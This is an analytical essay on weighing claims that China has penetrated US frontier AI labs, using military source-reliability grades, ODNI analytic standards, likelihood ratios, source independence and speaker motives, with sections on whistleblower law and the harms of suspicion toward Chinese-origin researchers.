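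The wording below comes from *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), a study for the US Army. Each percentage is the average probability that 37 army captains gave to a report being true when they knew only that letter or only that number.

| Source | Captains' average | Information | Captains' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Completely reliable | 86% | 1. Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
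| B. Usually reliable | 73% | 2. Probably true | 79% |
| C. Fairly reliable | 57% | 3. Possibly true | 61% |
| D. Not usually reliable | 36% | 4. Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E. Unreliable | 18% | 5. Improbable | 21% |
| F. Reliability cannot be judged | none | 6. Truth cannot be judged | none |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, not that the grader judged the source or the claim to be bad, so Samet did not ask the captains for a percentage for either grade.

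American analysts also follow rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The relevant ones are Directives 203 and 206, whose current versions date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They grew out of earlier failures. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that described confidence without explaining the terms they used. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to express their uncertainty properly.

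Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns percentages to probability words. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99%. Harris and Harris did not have to follow the directive because they were not writing for an intelligence agency. But if they meant "almost certainly" in the official sense, they were claiming at least a 95% probability that China has penetrated *all* the frontier labs, which is a very strong claim to rest on interviews.

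The directive also tells analysts to distinguish information, assumptions and judgements, and to explain what happens to a judgement if an assumption behind it is wrong. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent illustrates the difference with an officer's report on a reconnaissance flight. The officer says that there is a new airfield, that its longest runway is 10,000 feet, and that it is "almost certainly" military. The runway is visible in the photograph, but the military purpose is a judgement. The former defense official who told Harris and Harris that the CCP had almost certainly penetrated all the labs, and severely, gave a judgement without the evidence behind it. The brothers' own line on algorithmic secrets is harder to classify because it begins "In our assessment, we should assume". In the directive's terms, an assessment is a conclusion, while an assumption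 is something supposed in order to reach one.

Analysts must not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence either. "Likely" describes the event, while "high confidence" describes the evidence behind the judgement. Kelly and colleagues object that the two can't be fully separate, because an analyst who gives an event a 99% chance can hardly have low confidence in that judgement. This seems right, and it bears on the defense official's claim, because a person can reasonably say "roughly even odds" on thin evidence but needs much more evidence to say "almost certainly".

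Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source they can and describe whatever affects its quality, such as its access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of its information, and the possibility that someone is deceiving it. Harris and Harris describe the defense official's expertise, but not whether he had seen anything from inside a lab or when he left government, which are the facts a reader most needs. Official assessments often have the same gap because agencies remove the sourcing before they publish.

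### How consistently people use the grades

Samet's captains were near the end of an intelligence course, and 21 of the 37 had used the scale before. They largely agreed on how to rank the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings. When Samet tested them again two weeks later, their answers were fairly close to their earlier ones. But they disagreed widely about what a grade meant in numbers. Their estimates ran from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". One captain could therefore pass on a report that he thought was probably false, and another could read the same grade as an 80% chance that it was true.

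Most of the captains also linked the letter to the number. Twenty-seven expected a B source to come with a 2, and so on down the scale, while only ten answered as if the letter gave no clue to the number. Soldiers graded the same way in practice. Samet describes an earlier army field exercise in which matching pairs such as A1 and B2 made up 87% of ratings. B2 alone made up 74%, so the grades did little to help readers distinguish between reports. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course departed from their instructors' answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information.

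When the captains had both grades, the number mattered more than the letter. A one-step drop in the number lowered their estimates about as much as a two-step drop in the letter. All but two said they would choose the number if they could have only one grade. Samet suggested replacing the pair with a single figure for the chance that the report is true.

Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales. The participants saw grades without any report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. A better letter or number raised the ratings in both groups, and the analysts' ratings followed much the same pattern as the public's. When the letter and the number conflicted, the analysts thought a confirmed report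 from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable report from a reliable one (A5), but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy.

David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues found in 2023 that analysts were less consistent when repeating a judgement if the letter and the number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues, who included Mandel, suspected that the scoring method had produced this result. When they used a different method, the pattern disappeared in both the new and the old data, so it is unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent. Samet's finding that one grade means different things to different people does not depend on this, and it is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to turn a grade into a probability.

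### Grades for three of the claims

Harris and Harris know who their sources are and may know how often those sources have been right, so they could assign letter grades that a reader can't. The grades below are ones a reader could assign.

The account of Google research in Chinese universities gets F3. The former senior intelligence official is anonymous, so readers can't judge his track record. His story is possibly true because it describes an event, he plausibly had access to such cases, and it fits China's known interest in American AI. Someone who had worked with him might rate it B2. The case of the former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms doesn't raise the 3 to a 1, because it may be a different event. The main doubt is what "unpublished research" covers, since it could be a draft paper or something far more valuable.

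The footnote from the former OpenAI researcher is also an F, and its number is hard to choose. The claim that OpenAI's leaders think China has probably got in is possibly true, a 3. The claim that China *has* got in could be a 6, judging only by what the researcher gives us. But graders are supposed to use everything else they know, and one who accepts the argument from weak security would give it a 2. This is a drawback of the scale for claims like these. The number measures how believable a statement is, so it can be good even when the person who made the statement contributed no evidence.

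Andreessen gave his name, but he has no known record of reporting on foreign spies, so he gets an F too. He may not even have meant his remark as a report. A 4 seems fair for the claim that all the research and code of every American lab is downloaded nightly, and a 5 is defensible. Many graders would give a 2 to the much weaker claim that China has at some time obtained code from an American lab. Samet's captains gave a 4 an average probability of 38% and a 2 an average of 79%, so the wording of the claim can by itself double the probability assigned to it.

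## When many voices count as one

The Admiralty scale gives its best grade for information, a 1, to reports that other sources confirm. Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they reached their view separately. Claims of penetration can easily seem confirmed, because a search turns up many people and publications that say much the same thing.

Suppose a listener starts at even odds and hears three reports, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If the second and third speakers only repeat the first, they would have done so whether or not the first was right, so their reports each have a ratio of 1. The odds are then 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, and more people repeating the first report would not change them.

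Two reports of a theft are independent, in the sense that matters here, if hearing one doesn't change the chance of hearing the same from the other once we suppose that the theft happened (or that it didn't). We have to suppose one or the other first because two honest witnesses to a real theft will tend to agree just because it happened. Reports are not independent if the witnesses have talked to each other or rely on the same colleague or document. The same is true if they rely on the same argument. Two former officials who have never met may both infer penetration from weak security, and if the inference fails for one, it fails for the other.

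### Partly independent witnesses

Most speakers are partly independent and partly repeat what others say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider who makes up her own mind has a 60% chance of saying that a lab is penetrated if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. She is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, so her ratio is 3. A second insider judges the same way, but half the time he adopts whatever she said. Once she has made the claim, he has an 80% chance of making it too if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false, so his ratio is only 1.33. Even if he copies her just one time in ten, his ratio is about 2.3.

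In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a reliable witness as always reporting the truth and an unreliable one as reporting at random. If a witness is equally likely to be either kind, and an unreliable witness reports penetration half the time, one report of penetration has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three reports from independent witnesses have a combined ratio of 27. If the three witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, the combined ratio is only 9. Three former counterintelligence officers could be such a group if they all learned the same rules of thumb for judging whether a company has been penetrated.

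Bovens and Hartmann also found that two reports from one source can sometimes be worth more than two from separate sources. This happens when the listener starts out distrustful and an unreliable source would rarely give that report by chance, so repetition suggests that the source is reliable. The exception doesn't apply to someone who simply repeats a story, because the model assumes that an unreliable source chooses each report independently of the last.

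Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between reports can't make a claim more credible if none of the reports does so alone. If each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is still 1. Many commentators offer only the argument from weak security. They add no evidence for a listener who already knows that argument, even if each of them thought of it independently.

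### The chain from the Gladstone interviews

The claim that states steal model weights from the labs has passed through at least six publications.

1. Between 2022 and early 2024, lab insiders told the Harris brothers that this was happening regularly. If anyone saw a theft or its traces, the observation enters the chain here. Harris and Harris write that they have worked for years with "a network of insiders", and they call the Silicon Valley gossip mill "surprisingly reliable" for anticipating what comes next in AI. People in such a network talk to one another, so several insiders may have passed on a single story.

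2. In June 2024 Edouard Harris made a similar claim to The Washington Times (2024), relaying what he had heard.

3. In April 2025 the brothers repeated the insiders' claim in their own report. One of the links on that page leads to the Washington Times story, where the reader meets the brothers again. They probably included it to show that they had spoken publicly before, but anyone who counts links as sources would count them twice. This is circular reporting, in which a claim comes back to its author looking like confirmation. The report also contains new material, including the two flaws at OpenAI and the account of Google research in Chinese universities.

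4. TIME added the theft from a data center, and a second attack that would have knocked a similar facility offline for months if it had succeeded. Both are new events, but they too come from the brothers, so they depend on the same two people having understood and reported their sources correctly.

5. In May 2025 The Washington Times (2025) put the line that all the labs are "almost certainly" penetrated at the end of a story about a House Judiciary Committee hearing. No lawmaker or witness in the story makes the claim, though a hasty reader could think that Congress had heard it. Twelve days later The Washington Times used the line again, in a story about an event at a think tank. Neither story adds an observation.

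6. In April 2026 the claim about weights reached Congress. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that "insiders believe" states regularly steal weights, and gave the Gladstone report as his only source. He works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The word "believe" is more careful than the brothers' own wording. But he uses the present tense for something insiders had said by early 2024, and he does the same with the joke about "the leading Chinese AI lab".

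A reader who gave each of the six publications a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 729. The insiders behind the claim about weights may have had good evidence, but repeating their claim doesn't make that more likely.

Aschenbrenner's essay is partly separate from this chain. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines the "(inevitable) discovery" that China has infiltrated the leading labs. He goes further here than in his remarks about security, because he assumes the infiltration, but the passage is part of a scenario and he describes no actual incident. Harris and Harris cite the essay to support the view that a short conversation can give away a very valuable secret. They attribute the same view to current and former lab researchers, many of whom had presumably read the essay, since the brothers call it influential.

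David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, calls the labs "prime targets" in his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He doesn't draw on Gladstone. He argues from White House statements about distillation and from the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding is also the engineer in the Gladstone report, and Mahmood discusses him at length. A trial is much better evidence than an anonymous remark, but this is still one case even when several sources cite it.

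### The evidence in the footnote

Harris and Harris add a footnote to the insiders' claims that begins "These concerns were justified" and lists public reports of Chinese spying. Apart from the Ding case, its examples are phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a stolen Microsoft key, break-ins at broadband providers and the theft of private data used to train AI models. The footnote describes none of them as a theft of model weights, the insiders' most serious concern, and the only example of hacking aimed at OpenAI is an attack that failed.

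The security company Proofpoint found that attack in May 2024. Someone had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Traces of language pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint could not link the campaign with high confidence to a specific state objective. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) repeated Proofpoint's finding.

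In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been the targets. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the group sent emails posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening it would have shown a list of error messages while, in the background, the malware let the group control the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip. Its security team then contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted, and found that the company's filters had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

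The group also emailed employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally protect. OpenAI says those attempts failed too, but explains only how it stopped the corporate emails. The case therefore belongs at level 2 (attempted and blocked), with a little doubt about the personal accounts.

The same failed attack appears in at least seven places. OpenAI posted its case study a second time as a web page, *SweetSpecter* (2024), and Fiegerman (2024) relayed it for Bloomberg in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. The Harris brothers and Mahmood mentioned the attack later. Only Proofpoint and OpenAI observed anything themselves, and both observed the same campaign.

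A shared mistake suggests that Mahmood's testimony drew on the Gladstone report. In that report, Harris and Harris call the hackers "Diplomatic Specter" and leave out that OpenAI blocked the emails. Mahmood uses the same name and leaves out the same fact, although he correctly writes that the group was "attempting" an attack. He cites OpenAI, but OpenAI calls the group SweetSpecter, and its account of the campaign contains the words "diplomatic specter" only in the address of a link to another company's research. Mahmood could have taken the name from that link, but he more likely took it from the Gladstone report, which he cites twice in the same part of his testimony.

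If two sources who could not have been in contact name the same lab, month and stolen file, their agreement is powerful evidence, because coincidence is very unlikely. But if one could have read the other's account, the same match is a reason to suspect copying.

### Who speaks, out of thousands

Speakers who don't copy each other can still mislead the public if it hears only from those with something alarming to say. Suppose 300 people could talk about a lab that hasn't been penetrated, and each independently has a 1% chance of claiming that it has. The chance that none of them makes the claim is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one will.

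If the lab is penetrated and each person has a 3% chance of saying so, someone almost certainly will. Each person's claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the news that "an insider says the lab is penetrated" has a ratio of only about 1.05, because the listener would probably have heard it even if the lab were not penetrated.

Knowing how many people made the claim would be far more useful. On these numbers, the listener should expect about three claims if the lab is clean and nine if it is penetrated. Exactly nine would multiply the odds of penetration by about 52, while exactly three would divide them by about 16. These figures hold only if all 300 employees were free to speak and did not influence each other, and lab employees meet neither condition. For instance, someone who has read an investigation file usually isn't allowed to talk about it.

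The largest labs have thousands of employees. Among 3,000 people, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per person gives the same 95% chance of at least one false alarm, and former employees, contractors and investors add to the number who might speak. It is therefore unsurprising when somebody with inside experience of a large lab says that it is penetrated. The claim warrants its full ratio only if the listener chose the speaker for a reason other than the claim, for example by deciding in advance to ask the head of security and to give the answer, whatever it was, as much weight as its quality allowed.

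The Gladstone report raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, but they attribute to one man the judgement that all the labs are almost certainly and severely penetrated. If each of 100 people had a 1% chance of saying this when it was false, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would say it. At 3% each, the chance would be 95%. The brothers don't say how many people they asked about penetration, or how many disagreed or didn't know.

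Harris and Harris do give such figures on another question, the risk that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. They write that typical estimates ran from 10% to 80%, that they had discussed the risk with 12 current or former lab researchers, and that those with a financial interest in the labs answered much like those without. Readers would have learned more from a similar note on penetration of the labs than from another quotation.

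Some sources also choose themselves. During a lab tour, a researcher quietly took Jeremie Harris aside, urged him to be more ambitious and asked him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI research. Worried employees have more reason than their contented colleagues to approach investigators like the Harris brothers. Their accounts help investigators learn about problems that a lab would rather hide, but are a poor guide to how many of its staff believe that spies have got in.

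### When two unnamed people count as two

"Two people familiar with the matter" may be two witnesses, or one witness and the colleague he told over lunch. Before a reader counts them as two, the article should disclose:

- that they are different people, and not one person whom it describes in two ways;
- what each could see in their job, and when;
- how each one knows, and, if someone told them, that it wasn't the other source or a shared document;
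- that each gave an account before the reporter revealed what the other had said;
- which lab and what kind of penetration each was talking about.

An article can do all this without naming its sources. It might explain that one source saw a lab's server logs in 2025, that the other found the stolen files during a separate government investigation, and that neither knew about the other. If it discloses only part of this, the second source still adds some evidence, but perhaps no more than the insider who copies half the time. If it discloses nothing, a cautious reader would count the two as one source.

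A reader should count only one source for the theft from a data center. An operator who saw the break-in and an official who saw the stolen material would be an excellent pair of witnesses, but TIME mentions the brothers' talks with operators and officials only in general and doesn't make clear whether both groups described the theft or just one person did. The former defense official and the former Pentagon executive, whose remarks are very similar, fail the first item on the list. So do the former OpenAI researcher who described the two flaws and the one who guessed that China had probably got in, since Harris and Harris never make clear that these researchers are two people.

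## What the speakers stand to gain or lose

Speakers who have never met can still have the same motive for making a claim. A motive doesn't make the claim false. A man who sells burglar alarms may be right that thieves broke in next door. But a motive can make people more likely to make a claim when it is false, and the salesman might have told much the same story if nobody had broken in.

Suppose a speaker with no motive has a 60% chance of calling a lab penetrated if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't, and a motive raises those chances to 80% and 60%. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, the same drop as for an insider who copies a colleague half the time. Even a sincere speaker's claim is no evidence if he would make it whether or not it was true. A motive can affect sincere speakers because people look harder for reasons to believe what suits them, and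 usually find some.

A speaker's motive matters most when the listener has only the speaker's word. Proofpoint, which sells email security and so profits from fear of phishing, described a phishing campaign that OpenAI later confirmed. After that, nobody had to rely on Proofpoint's word. Hardly any of the people who say the labs are penetrated have offered anything that others could confirm.

### Who gains if people believe it

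Andreessen and Horowitz made their claims while arguing for open models. Their firm led a funding round in December 2023 for Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. If closed labs can't keep secrets, restrictions on companies like Mistral protect very little. The firm's financial interest is less clear than its policy position, though, because it also bought shares in OpenAI in 2023. Khosla, who argued for secrecy in the same dispute, had also invested in OpenAI.

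The Harris brothers advise governments, and their company produced its 2024 report on AI risk under a $250,000 State Department contract. Their 2025 report explains how the United States could secure a government-backed project to build superintelligence. The worse the labs' security looks, the stronger the case for such a project and for hiring people who know how to protect it. But the brothers also reported that the labs' security had improved and admitted that they did not know which Chinese companies had received stolen secrets. They would probably have left out both points if they had only wanted to alarm their readers.

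Steinman's company and Strider both gain customers when companies worry about spies. Yet Steinman made one of the strongest claims and Strider's chief executive one of the most cautious, so commercial interest can't explain the whole difference. A vendor may also know more than most people because clients show it their incidents, but Steinman didn't say his claim came from clients.

Dismissed employees may want revenge or vindication. By June 2024 Aschenbrenner had both possible motives, and a financial one as well, because he was starting an investment firm focused on advanced AI. These motives can't explain the security memo he wrote while OpenAI still employed him. He received a formal warning for the memo, so it is better evidence that he was worried about security than anything he said after he left. In general, it helps to look for what a speaker said before the motive arose.

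Government agencies gain money and authority from a large threat. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That figure counts investigations, not spies, and it can rise because the bureau assigns more agents to such cases. After the arrest at OpenAI, Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of "cutting-edge super intelligence technology" a serious threat to national security (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The complaint did not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings.

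An agency can also have reasons to keep quiet about a case. A foreign spy who has spent years inside an important company embarrasses the people whose job is to catch spies, and confirming the case may warn the spy. So officials can have good reasons both to exaggerate the general threat and to say nothing about a particular lab.

Some defence-technology executives want the labs to hire only US citizens. Their own companies already do this for many jobs, because security clearances normally require citizenship. A rule requiring this of the labs would change little for the defence companies but would deprive the labs of many researchers. Those researchers might look for work elsewhere, though rarely on classified projects.

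AI labs gain from being able to hire foreign workers. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires, whom she described as a "national strategic asset". Mulligan may be right, but OpenAI competes to hire these people and would benefit from the policy.

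### One claim, opposite policies

People use the claim that China has penetrated the labs to argue for conflicting policies. Horowitz sees it as a reason to publish models, since secrecy has failed, while people who want a government project say the models should be properly secured. Others conclude that the labs should hire fewer foreigners, or that Congress should give the counterintelligence services more money. Someone who wants to slow AI down could also argue that a company should not build models it can't protect.

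Agreement between political opponents is much less reassuring here than usual. Opponents normally have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. An advocate of open models and an advocate of a government project disagree about almost everything else, but neither gains by questioning the claim that the labs are penetrated. Only the labs have an obvious interest in disputing it, and listeners discount what they say for that reason.

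The speakers who say the labs have been penetrated favor different policies, so nobody can refute the claim by pointing to one speaker's agenda, and each speaker needs to be assessed separately. Andreessen's interest in open models may explain why he made the claim, but it doesn't explain why Aschenbrenner, who wanted the secrets guarded, made it too.

### The Pentagon's statement about Anthropic's staff

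In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a federal court that Anthropic created a security risk by employing foreign nationals, including people with ties to China. He was also the Pentagon's chief negotiator in a bitter dispute with the company. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

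In February 2026, an unnamed senior Pentagon official said the department would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Later that month Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. Anthropic sued, and Michael made his statement about its staff as part of the government's defence.

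Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon recorded no supply chain risk at Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Hegseth met the company's leaders on 24 February, and Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that he never described its models as "subject to compromise by a foreign adversary".

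Michael wrote the memo that justified the label. The Pentagon's regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating with Anthropic. The memo's passage on why the risk had grown lists Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a say in operations, its hostility in the press and its questions about a military operation, but not its foreign staff. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

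In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government's reasons "appear pretextual". But a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that two of three judges thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The judges' reasons concerned what Anthropic itself might do, not whether a foreign state had an agent on its staff.

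Michael described a risk but did not identify a spy. Anthropic very likely employs people with ties to China, but that would be just as true if all of them were loyal, and Michael would have had the same reason to tell the court. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a recruited or planted insider (level 4). It also does little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, because foreign nationals make up a large part of the workforce across the US technology industry.

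Anthropic's answer also came from an interested party. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's work for governments, said in a sworn declaration that its personnel go through US security clearance vetting, according to the news site AIChief. That vetting can only partly reassure people, and only about employees who hold clearances. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held clearances while they spied for Moscow.

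The 18-month vetting is better evidence than either man's statement because it came before the quarrel. But the department was keen to use Claude, so it had some reason to approve Claude's maker. Such vetting also mostly tests whether a company can be trusted with the government's secrets, and it could miss a well-hidden spy.

### What the companies gain from denial and from alarm

A lab that has suffered a breach has reasons to deny it or play it down. Its customers give it their data, its investors pay for secrets that competitors don't have, and officials might respond with rules it dislikes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab would deny penetration 95% of the time if it were clean and 80% of the time if it were penetrated. A denial would then lower a listener's estimate that the lab was penetrated from 50% to only about 46%.

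Labs also have reasons to stress foreign theft. Claims of theft help them argue for keeping their models closed and for government protection, and offer a flattering explanation of why Chinese competitors are catching up. Anthropic has long supported strict controls on chip exports to China. In February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, it cited the episode as a further reason for those controls. Distillation is a convenient complaint for a lab because the culprits are customers who broke the terms of service, so the lab can report a theft without admitting that anyone breached its security.

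A lab can therefore warn about China and deny a breach without contradicting itself, and neither statement is much help to a forecaster. An admission that its defences failed would be far stronger evidence if it went beyond what the law required the lab to disclose.

OpenAI reported the recording device to the FBI and publicly confirmed finding it in one of its offices, which it would hardly have done if there had been no device. It also offered reassurance, saying that "at this time" it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. As Tucker quotes it, this statement doesn't cover conversations, which are what a recording device collects. OpenAI could also have said it had "no indications" before it finished investigating. The company credited its own models with helping to trace the device, which gave it some publicity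 for its products.

### Speaking at a cost

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Few people risk a career over something they only half believe, so such statements should have a lower false-alarm rate. Aschenbrenner's memo is the best documented example about the labs, but it was about weak security. No named current employee of a lab is known to have risked a job by publicly claiming that a foreign state had penetrated the lab.

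Insiders can lose a lot by speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained, and they cover the kind of detail that would make a claim of penetration convincing, such as a server log or the name of a stolen file.

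Officials face harsher penalties. Someone who learned of a theft through classified intelligence can go to prison for describing it to a reporter, and former intelligence officers must submit much of their writing for review before publishing it. A reader can't tell whether the former senior intelligence official who told the Harris brothers about Google research in China left out the details because of these restrictions or had none to give.

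Anonymity makes speaking less risky, but it also removes most of the personal credit. The former OpenAI researcher who described the two flaws gained no fame from it. An anonymous speaker can still want a policy to change or a rival to suffer, as the Pentagon official who spoke to Axios plainly did.

The risks of speaking also make silence hard to interpret. Suppose an employee with access to investigations would speak out 50% of the time if the lab were penetrated and 5% of the time if it were clean. If she says nothing, a listener who started at even odds should lower their estimate that the lab was penetrated to about 34%. Now suppose a strict agreement makes her ten times less likely to speak in either case (5% and 0.5%). Her silence should then lower the listener's estimate only to about 49%. If she does speak, her speaking is still ten times as likely if the lab was penetrated as if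 it was clean, and that ratio would be higher if the agreement mainly deterred people with weak evidence.

### What US law protects

No federal law specifically protects employees who report security problems at AI labs, but several general laws and one California AI law offer partial protection.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main gap for a concern about spies |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law | It blocks trade-secret claims, but not dismissal |
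| Whistleblower law for defence contractors | Contractors' employees who report, for example, lawbreaking connected with a Pentagon contract | Poor security unrelated to the contract may not count |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders | It may cover a concealed breach, but not weak security alone |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who report a suspected breach of the law to an agency or a manager | Weak security may break no law |
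| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Most ordinary researchers fall outside it |

The last of these took effect in January 2026. It protects covered staff who go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the act or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. An employee in a covered job who reports that the company ignores this part of its framework therefore has a good claim to protection, but one who reports a suspicion that a colleague is passing gossip to a consulate probably has no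 such claim under this act.

A bill in Congress would fit the problem much better. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, obtain advanced AI technology by theft or other means. Both flaws at OpenAI seem to qualify. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could report a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements now discourage people from talking to the federal government. The bill went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025 and was still there in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce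 it.

None of these laws gives an employee general protection for telling a podcaster, a newspaper or a firm like Gladstone about a breach. The safest people to tell are officials, lawyers and managers, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about those reports. The public therefore hears disproportionately from people with no contract to break, such as investors and commentators, and from insiders willing to take a legal risk. A stronger law might produce better evidence without letting forecasters see any more of it.

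### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Loose claims of penetration also harm people who had no part in them. "The labs are full of Chinese spies" names nobody, so it casts some suspicion on every employee with a Chinese name. Dwoskin and colleagues describe how the arrest of a Saudi engineer in October 2026 quickly led to a debate about foreign staff in general.

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can happen when such suspicion guides policy. The department started the programme in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 were about "research integrity", which often meant that academics had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or funding on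 official forms. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or were abroad, where US police could not arrest them, so the lack of a conviction does not mean they were innocent.

Some of the cases ended without a conviction. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The jury in the trial of Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee could not agree on a verdict, and a judge then acquitted him.

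The effects reached many scientists who had not been charged. In a 2023 study, Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent, conducted between late 2021 and early 2022. About 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Xie's team also found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent accelerated after 2018, though the pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of that.

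The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran its National Security Division, said it had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly. He also said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, and that the threat from the Chinese government was real. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to restart the programme under another name, but the Senate did not.

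People who want stricter vetting reply that the danger is real even though one programme failed. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets from American companies. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to support intelligence work, and the state can threaten emigrants' relatives who still live in China. One insider who copied the weights of a leading model could do more damage than all the academics who filled in a form wrongly. On this view, a lab that ignores foreign ties out of politeness also fails its Chinese employees, because it leaves them to face pressure from the state alone.

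This is a good argument for vetting individuals, limiting what each employee can copy and helping staff whom a foreign service approaches, but a much weaker one for treating origin as evidence of guilt. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees with family in China and that two of them are spies. A check that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 52 people, of whom about 50 would be innocent. A rule that admitted only US citizens would also miss spies like Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia.

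General suspicion can also make spies harder to find. An employee whom a foreign service has tried to recruit is one of the few people who can describe the attempt firsthand. If she expects her employer to treat her as a suspect once she reports it, she has a strong reason to keep quiet.

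## Why the claims are hard to confirm or refute

Suppose one person correctly tells a reporter that a foreign service has recruited a researcher at lab A, and another wrongly says the same about lab B. If an employee hides a foreign service's approach, her employer can't confirm or deny it. This is one of several ways a true claim can go unconfirmed.

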